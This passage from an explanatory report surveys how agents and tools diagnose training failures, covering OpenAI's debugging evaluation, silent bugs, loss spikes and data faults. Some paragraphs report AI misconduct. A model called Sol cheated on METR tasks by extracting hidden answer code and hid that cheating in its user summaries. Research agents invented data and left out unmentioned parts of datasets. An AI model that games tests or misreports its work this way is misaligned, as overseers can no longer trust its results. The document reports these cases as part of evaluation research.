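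Even with this lenient rule, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that would take a person longer, though the estimates of human time were very rough. This pattern affects how much work agents can save. If an agent solves 32 bugs that take a researcher three hours each and fails on nine that take 30 hours each, it has solved 78 per cent of the bugs, but those bugs account for only 26 per cent of the hours (96 of 366). OpenAI has not published a breakdown of Astra's results by human time.

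OpenAI uses a stricter rule elsewhere in the Astra card. In a security test called SEC-bench Pro, a model has to write an input that triggers a particular vulnerability in a browser's JavaScript engine. The public grader was not accurate enough at determining whether the input worked because of the intended fault, so OpenAI had a second agent examine the solution and check whether repairing the relevant source files stopped the input from working. The equivalent check in a training experiment is to remove one fault and see whether the symptom disappears. In a large experiment this may require an expensive rerun, which is a good practical reason to accept a less strict check.

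Scores on the two OpenAI tests depend heavily on the choice of problems and the grading. In the same month, GPT-5.5 scored 1.7 per cent on OPQA and 50.5 per cent on the newer test, though both were drawn from OpenAI's past failures. OPQA contained problems that took a whole team more than a day, while the newer test includes bugs that took one researcher a few hours. OPQA also had the unsolvable problems, and perhaps a stricter grader. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much each difference contributed to the gap. But Astra's score does not mean that agents can now diagnose 78 per cent of a laboratory's training failures.

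### Looking for trouble without being told where

Six tasks in the debugging evaluation are audits, in which the agent has to rediscover problems that researchers had found in real experiments, without a hint about what to look for. Some of these problems were misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model acted against its developers' intentions. Others were bad reinforcement learning environments. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model learns, and a model trained in a bad one can learn the wrong thing.

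These six tasks come closest to the search for a silent bug, but OpenAI gives no separate score for them. Its description also doesn't make clear whether the six are among the 41 tasks or additional to them. If they are among the 41, the 32 tasks Astra solved could include all six or none of them, and these two results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether agents can audit an experiment unprompted.

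Even a perfect score on the six would not measure how often an agent raises false alarms. By OpenAI's description, every experiment in the set has something wrong with it, so an agent loses nothing by always reporting a problem. In daily use, most of what an auditor reads may be fine, and researchers would soon stop reading reports from an agent that flagged everything. Adding some healthy experiments to the set would fix this fairly easily, though one can never be quite sure that an experiment is healthy.

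### The bugs that are not in the set

The test has a deeper limitation that better grading would not remove. It could include a bug only if a researcher noticed that something was wrong and somebody then found the cause. This applies to the auditing tasks too, because people had already found those problems.

If a laboratory's experiments contain 100 bugs, of which researchers notice 60 and solve 50, only those 50 can become test tasks. An agent that scores 78 per cent on the test has solved 39 bugs. It might solve none or all of the other 50, so its success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 39 to 89 per cent. With the same test score, the agent could therefore be worse than the researchers, who solved 50 per cent, or much better.

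Unnoticed bugs seem to make up a substantial share of all bugs. About half of the problems that Wen and colleagues found at Amazon were silent, but a test made from solved cases probably has few silent bugs.

The set also does not show how often people fail. It includes only bugs that someone eventually solved, so comparing Astra's 78 per cent with a human score of 100 would be a mistake. Researchers at OpenAI presumably gave up on some other bugs, or worked around them without learning the cause, and an agent gets no credit for being able to solve those. Even for the bugs in the set, one researcher's success does not mean that another would have succeeded.

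This makes it hard to relate the score to OpenAI's standard for High capability in self-improvement, which its Preparedness Framework defines as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI uses the framework to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Astra is below the indicative threshold for High on the debugging test. But finding out how such an engineer would score would require giving the 41 bugs to engineers who had never seen them, with the same files and a time limit. The known solution times aren't a substitute because they come only from people who succeeded.

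Mowshowitz considers the High threshold "ludicrously high", although he agrees that GPT-5.5 did not meet it.

Selection affects the difficulty of the set in both directions. It leaves out bugs that researchers fix in ten minutes, so an agent may do better on everyday bugs than on those in the set. It also leaves out bugs that nobody solved, some of which are probably the hardest.

A better sample would take failures in the order researchers notice them, before anyone knows the cause. An agent and a researcher would work on each one separately, and the laboratory would record every case, including those neither solved. This would show how often each fails to find the cause. The sample would still miss bugs that nobody noticed. Finding those requires something like Amazon's comparison with a reference, or an agent that examines apparently healthy runs while people check its findings.

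### A private test

OpenAI chose the bugs, ran the models, graded the answers and published the results. Outsiders don't have access to the tasks or the transcripts. OpenAI has incentives to report both high and low scores. A high debugging score is a selling point in the launch announcement for GPT-5.6, where it appears under the heading that the model "accelerates OpenAI", but in the system card a score below the threshold supports the decision not to treat the model as High. The company does publish unflattering results, such as the low OPQA scores, and it admitted that OPQA was flawed. This is some reason to trust the figures, but it doesn't replace independent grading.

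An agent's measured ability can depend heavily on how the grader treats cheating, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly how long a task can take a person before the model fails half the time. Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. *GPT-5.6* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's estimates of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

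There is no public evidence that a model cheated on the debugging test. But an agent with access to a large codebase might find the later fix for a bug, which would make its answer look like an excellent diagnosis. A grader who reads only the final answer may not notice. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, the model often played down or omitted its cheating in its summary for the user, even though it had called its actions cheating in its reasoning.

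Keeping the debugging test private also prevents models from learning the answers from the web, which is how public tests lose much of their value. In the Astra card, OpenAI suspects that the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built on known browser vulnerabilities, is inflated because the model had seen some of them before. In one task, Astra could not exploit the vulnerability it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that. The debugging test's solutions could still get into the training data from inside the company, which holds both and has to keep them apart.

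Despite these faults, the debugging evaluation is valuable evidence, and I don't think a benchmark of planted bugs could replace it. Its bugs come from the codebases where researchers work, and nobody designed them to be found or to be hard. An agent has to search through all the irrelevant code and logs that surround a real bug. In BuggyMLE, a model invents the bugs, so they may not resemble the mistakes people make. The debugging evaluation also has rough figures for how much human effort the bugs took. If an agent helps with a bug that once took a researcher two days, the value of that help is easy to see.

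Such records may become harder to collect. OpenAI writes that its researchers already use GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures. If they give each new bug to an agent first, nobody will learn how long a person would have needed for the ones it solves. People will mostly work on the bugs that agents failed to solve, and a test made from those would understate what agents can do.

Laboratories are also hard to compare. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6 includes Claude and Gemini models in categories such as coding and science, but only OpenAI's own models under self-improvement. BuggyMLE has no results for OpenAI's models, so the two tests have no model in common. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, and he wants every laboratory to run every test that any of them runs. A reader of his GPT-5.5 review agreed but pointed out that the more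 organisations handle a test, the more likely it is to leak into training data. Sharing a test made from a company's internal code would also give that code to a competitor. An outside evaluator working on OpenAI's premises could avoid both problems by running other companies' models there and grading the answers independently.

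## Diagnosing failures in large training runs

A large language model does not fit on one GPU, so developers train it on hundreds or thousands of them. They usually combine several ways of dividing the work. With data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a part of the same layer. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The GPUs exchange numbers many times in every optimiser step, and all of them wait for the slowest.

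Large training runs add places where a fault can occur. A chip or network link can fail, or the code that divides the model can leave its parts inconsistent. Experiments also become expensive, because some failures appear only when the whole job runs. Engineers therefore work mostly from the run's logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and time series (regular measurements of things like power use and network traffic).

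Failures are frequent at this scale even when the hardware is good. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of training failures on a cloud platform, cites Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. That run used 16,384 GPUs and had 466 failures in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a single eight-GPU machine would average almost eight months between failures.

### Crashes, hangs and slow machines

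Jiang, Li and colleagues read 428 failure reports from the platform behind the 34.7-hour average in the first section. The jobs used an average of 941 GPUs or similar chips. Of the failures, 57.5 per cent were crashes during training, 21.3 per cent happened at launch, and 16.6 per cent were odd behaviour such as a hang or a slowdown. Hardware was the most common cause, especially the network and the chips, and users' own mistakes came second. The reports come from users who noticed a problem and could not solve it themselves, so silent bugs are probably rare among them.

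A hang is harder to trace than a crash because every GPU is waiting and they all look alike. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that collects records of the exchanges between GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool builds a graph of which GPUs are waiting for which, and an engineer can follow it back to the source of the hang. When a job is slow, the tool adds up the time each GPU spends in exchanges. The GPU causing the slowdown is usually the one with the lowest total, because it arrives last and never has to wait for the others. The analysis takes less than five seconds for 32,000 GPUs.

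Waiting for a stalled job to recover is rarely worthwhile. *CCL-D* (2026), a paper on diagnosing hangs and slowdowns, describes a cluster where 97 per cent of stalls longer than five minutes never recovered.

Finding the slow GPU does not explain why it is slow. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 GPUs, cites two studies of slow jobs. In one, 59 per cent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had a slow component. In the other, 42.5 per cent of jobs had stragglers, mostly because the work was unevenly divided or programs paused to clean up memory. In those cases the slow machine was healthy, so replacing it would not have helped.

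### Finding the useful lines in a log

The failed jobs on the cloud platform produced 17 gigabytes of logs on average, and engineers needed the logs in about 90 per cent of diagnoses. Searching for lines marked as errors is unreliable because, in a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8 per cent of the lines that pointed to the failure had that mark, and successful jobs also produce many harmless error lines.

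Jiang, Li and colleagues built a system, also called L4, that makes three comparisons instead. It first removes the kinds of log line that also appear often in earlier successful jobs with the same settings. It then counts each remaining kind on every machine and looks for a machine with unusual counts, since all machines should be doing nearly the same work. Finally, it compares training steps to find when the pattern changed.

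L4 identified the relevant log lines with an F1 score of 87.3 per cent (F1 combines the share of relevant lines found with the share of reported lines that are relevant). In 80 per cent of cases, the faulty machine was among the five that L4 ranked as most likely to be at fault. This saves engineers a lot of reading, but they still have to identify the faulty machine from that list and explain what went wrong.

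L4, like much of the automation in this area, uses no large language model. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) names TSGuard as the most direct evidence that language models can diagnose failures in AI clusters. TSGuard handles incidents from AI jobs in the cloud, including jobs other than training. Yang et al. (2025) report that TSGuard resolved 51.4 per cent of incidents by drawing on past ones, and 84.0 per cent when it also reasoned through a taxonomy of incident types. It did worse on user-caused incidents because their symptoms looked like infrastructure errors.

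These percentages are not comparable with the bug-fixing scores in the earlier sections. The survey defines accuracy in this field as the share of incidents for which the system predicts the correct label, and a label such as "network fault" can be correct without explaining the failure. The survey also notes that researchers have now tested diagnosis on real incidents in AI clusters, but have not tested the remedies based on those diagnoses.

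### AMD's runbooks

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026), published by the GPU maker AMD, describes agents that do more than label a failure. They work with MaxText-Slurm, AMD's open-source software for launching and monitoring training runs. A database records measurements from the GPUs, host machines, network and training program on one timeline, and keeps them if the job crashes. The agent, either Claude Code or Cursor (both commercial coding tools), follows runbooks, which are written instructions on what to query and how to interpret the result. It can read the logs, database and source code, but it cannot start or cancel jobs.

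The work goes in this order:

1. The agent reads the end of the job's log, classifies the failure (a hang, say, or a lack of memory), and extracts the settings and the progress so far.
2. It queries the database for GPU power and temperature, network errors, disk activity and processor load, and looks for a machine or a moment that stands out.
3. If the system looks healthy, it examines the training metrics, or profiles the computation to see which operations take the time.
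4. If it needs to, it reads the source code of the training program and its libraries.

Four of Huang and Gu's five cases are diagnoses of runs on 192 GPUs, far fewer than the thousands used in the largest runs. The other is a routine performance profile.

In one of these, throughput dropped from about 3,290 tokens per GPU per second to 2,620, recovered, and dropped again to 2,520, with no error message. The agent found that each drop coincided with network retransmissions (data resent because it had not arrived) on particular machines, while 20 of the 24 machines had none. It identified four machines to exclude. The user removed all four at once, and the next run reached 3,287, which is good evidence that the fault lay among them but does not show that each was faulty. The account does not explain what was wrong with their network links.

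Another run stopped because the coordinating program reported that two tasks had crashed. The agent noticed that one of these tasks had logged the report of its own crash, which a crashed process cannot do. It also found that the tasks' heartbeats, the regular signals that show a task is running, had stopped arriving 15 minutes before the shutdown. During those 15 minutes, the GPUs on both tasks' machines drew about 900 watts, the same as those on a neighbouring machine that nobody suspected. The agent concluded that the alarm was false. AMD's engineers attribute it to a design flaw in JAX, the library beneath the training program, that can block heartbeats. They had built the monitoring system because of this problem.

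In the most impressive case, the agent investigated a 1 per cent slowdown. A job restored from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) ran at 3,261 tokens per GPU per second, while an identical job that started fresh ran at 3,295. GPU use, power, network and disk were all comparable, but the agent found that the restored job had about 35 threads ready to run on each machine, compared with 18 for the fresh job. It searched the logs and code and found that restoring a checkpoint opened communication channels whose background threads never exited. Two patches raised the speed to 3,290. One closed the channels and the other removed some unnecessary compilation, so it is unclear how much of the gap the threads caused.

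The last diagnosis has the weakest support. Throughput began to decline around step 450, and every measurement of the system was normal. The model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A penalty for using these sub-networks unevenly spiked at the same step. The agent concluded that the routing had changed in a way that needed more communication. This is plausible, but the only evidence is the timing, since nobody reran the job with a different penalty.

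Huang and Gu say that each short prompt led to an actionable result within minutes, though they acknowledge that several cases were hard to attribute at first and needed repeated analysis and correction. They revise the runbooks after each incident, and the checkpoint case led to the one that checks for extra threads. A vendor chose these successful cases and gave no success rate for incidents that the runbooks did not yet cover. The two engineers warn that missing measurements or several simultaneous faults can mislead the agent, and they want a person to verify its advice before any drastic action.

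### An independent test on other distributed systems

A public benchmark gives some idea of how agents perform without a runbook written for the task, although it does not cover training. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, software that stores data or coordinates work across many machines. The agent gets the incident report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently marked the blocks at fault, then agreed on a final set.

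GPT-6 Astra did best. Its answers included 72.6 per cent of the correct blocks, but only 46.0 per cent of the blocks it named were correct. It found the right file 86.1 per cent of the time.

Astra's results depend heavily on what the report contains. Astra found 94.8 per cent of the blocks when the report included the name of the faulty method but no usable stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the moment of failure). It found 65.6 per cent when the report included neither the name of any faulty code nor a stack trace. A training job that hangs without an error message is closer to the second situation.

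Small choices early in the search had large effects. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates other programs, the decisive line was in a log that all the agents opened. In the successful runs, the agents searched the log for the word "Exception". In the failed runs, they looked for lines about leader election, found unrelated errors, and missed the decisive line. Even Astra's score varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs.

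Jiang, Liu and colleagues say the agents' main weakness is tunnel vision, meaning that they settle on an early explanation and seldom revise it. Only 26 of the 124 runs they examined ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened. I don't find this figure convincing, because an agent that starts in the right file has no reason to leave it. Of the successful runs, 9 of 80 ended outside the first two files, compared with 17 of the 44 unsuccessful ones, so the agents that failed had moved on more often than those that succeeded. The individual transcripts are better evidence for tunnel vision than this count.

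### A healthy loss curve and a broken model

All these methods need a symptom to start from. In 2022, an international project led by Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs, and its developers took ten days to notice that something was wrong. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the case in *Training with Confidence*.

The run used tensor parallelism, which splits most layers across GPUs. The normalisation layers were too small for splitting to be worth the communication, so each GPU kept a full copy. These copies had to receive the same updates to stay identical. The optimiser, from the DeepSpeed library, had a bug in gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient. For the layers that were not split, the optimiser clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. The copies therefore received different updates and slowly drifted apart.

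The loss and accuracy looked normal because each GPU went on using its own copy of the weights. The damage would appear only when someone merged the parts into one model, at the end of training or after a change in the number of GPUs. The developers found the bug by chance while investigating another error, and needed nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging the copies after 2,000 steps raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent, and merging them after 4,000 steps raised it by 4.7 per cent.

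An agent could do a good part of this diagnosis today. Once somebody knows that the copies differ, finding the cause takes a run on a few GPUs and a careful reading of the optimiser's code, which is similar to what agents do in BuggyMLE. The difficult step was deciding to compare the copies while the loss looked fine. None of the tests described so far measures whether an agent would think to do that in a run of this size, though the six audits in OpenAI's debugging evaluation come closest.

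### Rules that healthy runs obey

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, a system that makes such comparisons automatically. It learns rules from training programs that work and checks whether a new run follows them. One such rule is that an optimiser step must change the model's weights.

TrainCheck first records the function calls of the healthy programs and the state of their models and optimisers. It then generates candidate rules by filling in a few general templates, such as "these two values are equal" or "this call happens during that one", from the recordings. For each one, it collects the cases where the rule holds and where it fails, and searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

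TrainCheck can catch a bug like BLOOM's because its rule includes a condition. The rule "weights are equal on all GPUs" is false for most weights under tensor parallelism. It failed 38 times for every time it held in the recordings, so a method that keeps only the usual patterns would discard it. TrainCheck learned from a healthy run on just two GPUs that the rule holds for weights the program marks as not split. When the researchers reproduced the bug, clipping first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

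In testing, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors based on loss, accuracy and gradient size found two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

When TrainCheck had learned from five or six examples, its false alarm rate stayed below 2 per cent on programs without known bugs. Someone may still have a lot to read, because six examples produce about 3,000 rules. The researchers cut these to the 100 that seemed most important.

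A violated rule is a more specific symptom than a bad loss, but it is still a symptom. The alarms pointed to the exact root cause in 10 of the 18 detected cases and somewhere near it in the other eight. In one case, a user's model stopped learning after a move to several GPUs, and TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were relevant. Three of the violated rules showed that the program computed no gradients for the weights the optimiser held, that the optimiser did no arithmetic on them, and that they never changed. The researchers guessed that the optimiser had the wrong weights. They confirmed this in the code, where the multi-GPU software had replaced the model's weights after the optimiser had already been given the old ones. An agent seems suited to going through 100 alarms and forming a hypothesis, but the study did not try one.

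TrainCheck cannot inspect code written in lower-level languages, such as flash attention, a fast and widely used method of computing how tokens in a text relate to one another. It also stores only a fingerprint of each array of numbers, so it can detect that two arrays differ but not by how much. These limits prevent it from detecting many numerical faults.

### Small tests for large runs

The Amazon system from the first section covers some of this ground. Its agent can train a few layers of the real model for one step and compare the gradient g of each component with the gradient g_ref from a trusted implementation:

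relative error = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The component fails the test if its error is more than four times the measured noise. This test found a bug related to the BLOOM bug. With one model split across eight GPUs, the program summed the gradients of certain weights twice, which made them eight times too large (a relative error of 7). The loss still fell despite this error.

Comparisons of single parts matter because checks on whole runs miss most silent problems. Wen and colleagues report that checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, only one of which was silent. Comparisons of single parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems.

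The same approach helps with crashes. One job on eight machines ran out of memory in its first step on long texts. The logs showed that the GPUs at the end of the pipeline had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once. The agent reproduced the error on a single machine in about three minutes, even with the model divided in other ways, which ruled out the pipeline and the network. It then read the code and found an operation that reserved space for every pairing of a token with a stored entry, including pairings that the model never used. Four texts of 4,914 tokens each, with one entry per token, would need about 368 gigabytes. The agent's exact formula for the reserved space matched all 16 memory requests in the logs. The agent found the cause in half an hour on one machine.

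Another fault in the same study was a rounding error. To save memory, a program stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and updated them in place. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a weight by about that much or less, so the new value rounds back to the old one. Only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude can change, and if the weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 8 per cent of them. Wen and colleagues measured the effect and found that 92 per cent of the weights that should have changed did not, although the loss looked normal throughout.

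Fifty of the 61 diagnoses reached the responsible code. Amazon reports these results about its own system. The runs used at most 16 machines with eight GPUs each, so the study does not show whether the method finds faults that arise only among thousands of machines. The step test also needs a trusted implementation to compare with, and one of the five models did not have one yet.

A damaged chip may occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. It may do so only on particular inputs, so it can pass a general stress test. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) examines how such faults affect models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused a brief spike in the loss, some turned values into "not a number", and some left the weights permanently different. Recomputing the latest step as soon as the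 fault was detected largely repaired the damage. Recomputation also takes little compute and can help diagnose the fault. If the spike disappears when a healthy chip processes the same batch from the same saved state, the first chip is the likely cause. If it returns, the next things to check are the code and the batch.

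## Tracing a failure to the data

After an engineer rules out the hardware, the failure could still come from the code or the data, and the data is usually harder to examine. Bad data can cause a failure even when the training code has no bugs, and the bad examples may number only a few thousand among billions.

### The data pipeline

Training data passes through several programs before it reaches the model. Developers call this sequence of programs a data pipeline, and each step has its typical faults:

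| Step | Purpose | Typical fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Gather texts, code or labelled examples | Wrong labels, damaged files |
| Filtering | Remove junk | Junk gets through, or useful text disappears |
| Deduplication | Remove copies | The model sees some texts far more often than intended |
| Tokenising and packing | Cut text into tokens and fit them into sequences of fixed length | Texts lose their beginning or end |
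| Shuffling | Mix the order | Similar examples arrive together |
| Splitting | Keep some examples out of training for testing | Test examples leak into training |

Leakage is unusual because its symptom is a good score, which developers rarely investigate. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model in effect memorises the data, so its score overstates how well it will do on new examples.

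Wrong labels can spread from one data set to the next. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that some wrong answers in language-model benchmarks had been copied unchanged from older data sets. A program can also misread a correct label, as in the BuggyMLE project with the off-by-one numbering. When a coding model learns by reinforcement, tests take the place of labels, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports faulty tests in 55 per cent of 2,001 audited tasks.

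*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains trained a 12-billion-parameter model on about 10.6 trillion tokens. The loss spiked twice at the very start. The team traced the spikes to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times, and removed all sequences with fewer than 82 different tokens.

After that, the loss still dipped at regular intervals. The pipeline cut long documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens, and some documents yielded several identical sequences. It then sorted the sequences by a hash, a number computed from their content. This mixes different texts well, but it puts identical sequences side by side because they have the same hash. Each phase of training used 16 parts sorted this way, and the duplicates came up at about the same point in every part. The loss therefore dipped 16 times per phase,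 or roughly once every 11,500 steps in the first phase. Such regularity suggests a cause in the pipeline, because the content of web pages is unlikely to repeat at that interval. The team left the duplicates in because they were hard to remove and did no measurable harm.

About halfway through the run, another curve dropped because the team had just moved from 32 machines to 16 without changing the batch size. The curve showed a penalty for using the model's expert sub-networks unevenly, which the program computed from a running count within each optimiser step. With fewer machines, each step had more micro-batches, so the count came closer to the true average and the penalty came out lower, although the model behaved as before. The run also switched to a data mixture with more code after 58 per cent of the tokens, so someone who saw only the curve could easily have blamed the data by mistake.

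### Why reading the data is seldom enough

One full batch in the JetBrains run had 33.6 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 70 days of reading without a break to finish it. Engineers therefore read samples or search for problems they already suspect.

According to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a practitioner's guide, loss spikes usually come from badly shuffled or uncleaned data, but the batch just before a spike often looks normal because the problem started many steps earlier.

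A batch that looks suspicious may not have caused the failure. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on the open language model OLMo 2, reports many long repetitions of short pieces of text in batches where spikes had occurred. However, the same repeated text could cause a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. It also appeared in batches without a spike. Removing documents with 32 or more repetitions made spikes less frequent but did not end them. Repeated text therefore makes spikes more likely, but it may not have caused the particular spike an engineer is trying to explain.

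### Telling a data fault from a code fault

Since reading is not enough, the engineer has to experiment. The simplest experiment is to run the same code on a small data set that models have trained well on before. If the symptom remains, the code is more likely to be the cause. If it disappears, the data is more likely, but the code may still have a bug that only shows up on data with some feature the small data set lacks. For example, the gradient accumulation bug from the first section would have no effect if all the texts had the same length.

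Swapping both the data and the code gives a better answer than swapping only one. The engineer runs the suspect data and the clean data through two independently written training programs, which makes four runs. A data fault should make both programs fail on the suspect data, while a code fault should make the same program fail on both data sets. If only one of the four runs fails, the data and the code produce the failure together. If the two programs share the code that loads the data, a bug in that code will look like a data fault.

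When a spike occurs at a particular step, the engineer can replay the same batches from a different checkpoint. If the spike reappears, the batches are probably enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the state of the run (the weights and whatever the optimiser has stored) must have contributed. This test only works if replaying the batches from the original checkpoint reproduces the spike, because otherwise its absence from another checkpoint means little.

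### The loss spikes of PaLM

The best-known case is Google's training of PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters. The loss spiked roughly 20 times according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes, and dozens of times according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), by Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta. Molybog and colleagues write that Google's team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, including those from just before and during the spike, and that the spike did not return.

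When the team later fed the skipped data through the model, no spike occurred, so the data alone was not the cause. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the batch interfered with the state of the training run at that moment. On this view, changing either the batch or the state would have prevented the spike, so calling the batch "bad" is misleading. Their summary does not mention a control run from the same checkpoint with the batches left in, which could have ruled out the restart itself as the reason the spike did not recur.

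The state matters because of how the optimiser works. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. One, m, is the average of recent gradients, and the other, v, is the average of their squares. At each step it changes the weight by

−learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same batch can therefore change the weights differently depending on the batches before it. *COPUS* gives a simple example. When developers increase the batch size and the learning rate together, v still reflects the old gradients for a few steps, so the updates are briefly too large and the loss can spike.

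Molybog and colleagues argue that Adam can enter a state in which its updates are large but almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. They trained four models with hardware, code and data that differed from Google's. The largest, with 546 billion parameters, had similar spikes, most of which passed within about a dozen steps without skipping any data. The 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smaller ones did not diverge. They blame Adam because it is the only element common to all the large runs. This is rather weak evidence, since Google used a modified version of a related optimiser, Adafactor. Molybog and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to repeat the experiment with a different kind of optimiser.

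In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled experiments on small models, using high learning rates to provoke spikes. When they skipped the batches that triggered brief spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes came later. In five pairs of otherwise identical runs, adding adjustable scaling factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes.

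Chen and colleagues also studied runs that trained normally for a long time and then deteriorated permanently. The cause was numerical, though an engineer might well suspect the most recent data. A language model's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect its predictions. During training, all the scores can drift upwards together, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But in bfloat16, the 16-bit format from the previous section, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows from about 0.008 near 1 to 0.5 near 100. Scores of 100.0 and 100.2 both become 100, although the second token should be 22 per cent more probable than the first. When the researchers changed only the precision of this layer, lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and 32-bit precision prevented it for as long as they trained.

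It is unclear how far this explains spikes in the largest models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists their mechanism as an open problem, and developers still rely on restarts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training run for a model with 375 billion parameters in which 69 per cent of the spike episodes in the first phase occurred on stretches of training that the team later discarded. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training Ling, a model with 300 billion parameters, by skipping the update when the loss spikes and randomly putting the same data back into later batches. This resembles the PaLM replay, but its purpose is to keep the run going.

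### How well agents find faults in data

Agents have a harder task when nobody tells them what is wrong with a data set. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) collected 221 real faults that users or maintainers had reported on eight data platforms. In one, the data set was described as having 194 stories, but the file had only 190. The average case had two files totalling 3.6 million tokens. A model passed if it identified the known fault and gave at least one correct piece of evidence. Another model graded the answers and agreed with human graders in 98 per cent of the 92 cases checked.

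Without hints, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 29.9 per cent of the faults. When the hint named the files and described part of the problem, the best score was 78.3 per cent. This suggests that the main difficulty was knowing where to look. DeepSeek-R1 had no tool for running code, so it could not count the stories that way. The older GPT-4 had such a tool but found only 10.9 per cent of the faults without hints. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current agents would probably do better, but published results for them are scarce.

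The benchmark also gives no false-alarm rate, and false alarms are a serious problem when models check labels. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models looking for annotation errors wrongly flagged about 5 to 15 per cent of the labels in each data set. On a set of about 50,000 images, GPT-4o flagged 2,805 correct labels that someone would then have to check, compared with 4,866 when labels were picked at random.

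Simpler methods sometimes do as well as language models. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, planted wrong brand names in 500 product listings. A language model found them with an F1 score of 0.833, compared with 0.721 for a simple rule, because it could match brands to the products they make. On the task of deciding whether two listings described the same product, a rule scored 0.950 and the model 0.948. This is a small study by one researcher, but it is a good reason to try a simple rule first.

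Land's method looks for wrong labels in benchmarks by comparing many models' answers. If strong models miss a question that weak ones get right, the official answer may be wrong. Of the questions it flagged, 81 per cent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The method is much more precise than the label checks in *ACT as Human*, but it needs many models' answers to the same questions, which nobody has for most training data.

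### Detecting leakage

Leakage is easier to detect in code than most data faults because it often follows a known pattern. A program may use the same examples for training and testing, choose between models by their test scores, or compute averages over the whole data set before splitting it. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a tool that recognises these three patterns without running the program and is 92.9 per cent accurate. That figure is less informative than it looks, because if only one program in ten had leakage, a tool that never reported leakage would be 90 per cent accurate. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds a language model to guide the repair rather than to detect the leakage.

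Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for leakage in two agent systems that carry out whole research projects, from idea to paper. They flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random. With 20 per cent flipped, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly would average 80 per cent, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the agents had used the test labels. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes invented data or used only part of the supplied data without mentioning it in the paper. Both systems also used test scores to choose which experiments to report, so the reported scores could still be too high.

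Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit such projects for four faults, including leakage. It classified 51 per cent of cases correctly when given only the finished paper, and 74 per cent when also given the logs and code. Agents that diagnose failures need the logs and code too, because a data fault may not show up in a summary of the results.

An agent can guess the right cause of a failure without opening anything that supports it, so *DataTrace* (2026) grades the cause and the evidence separately. It has agents trace faults such as a renamed column through 83 database environments. A similar test for faults in training data would be useful.

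### From a behaviour back to its examples

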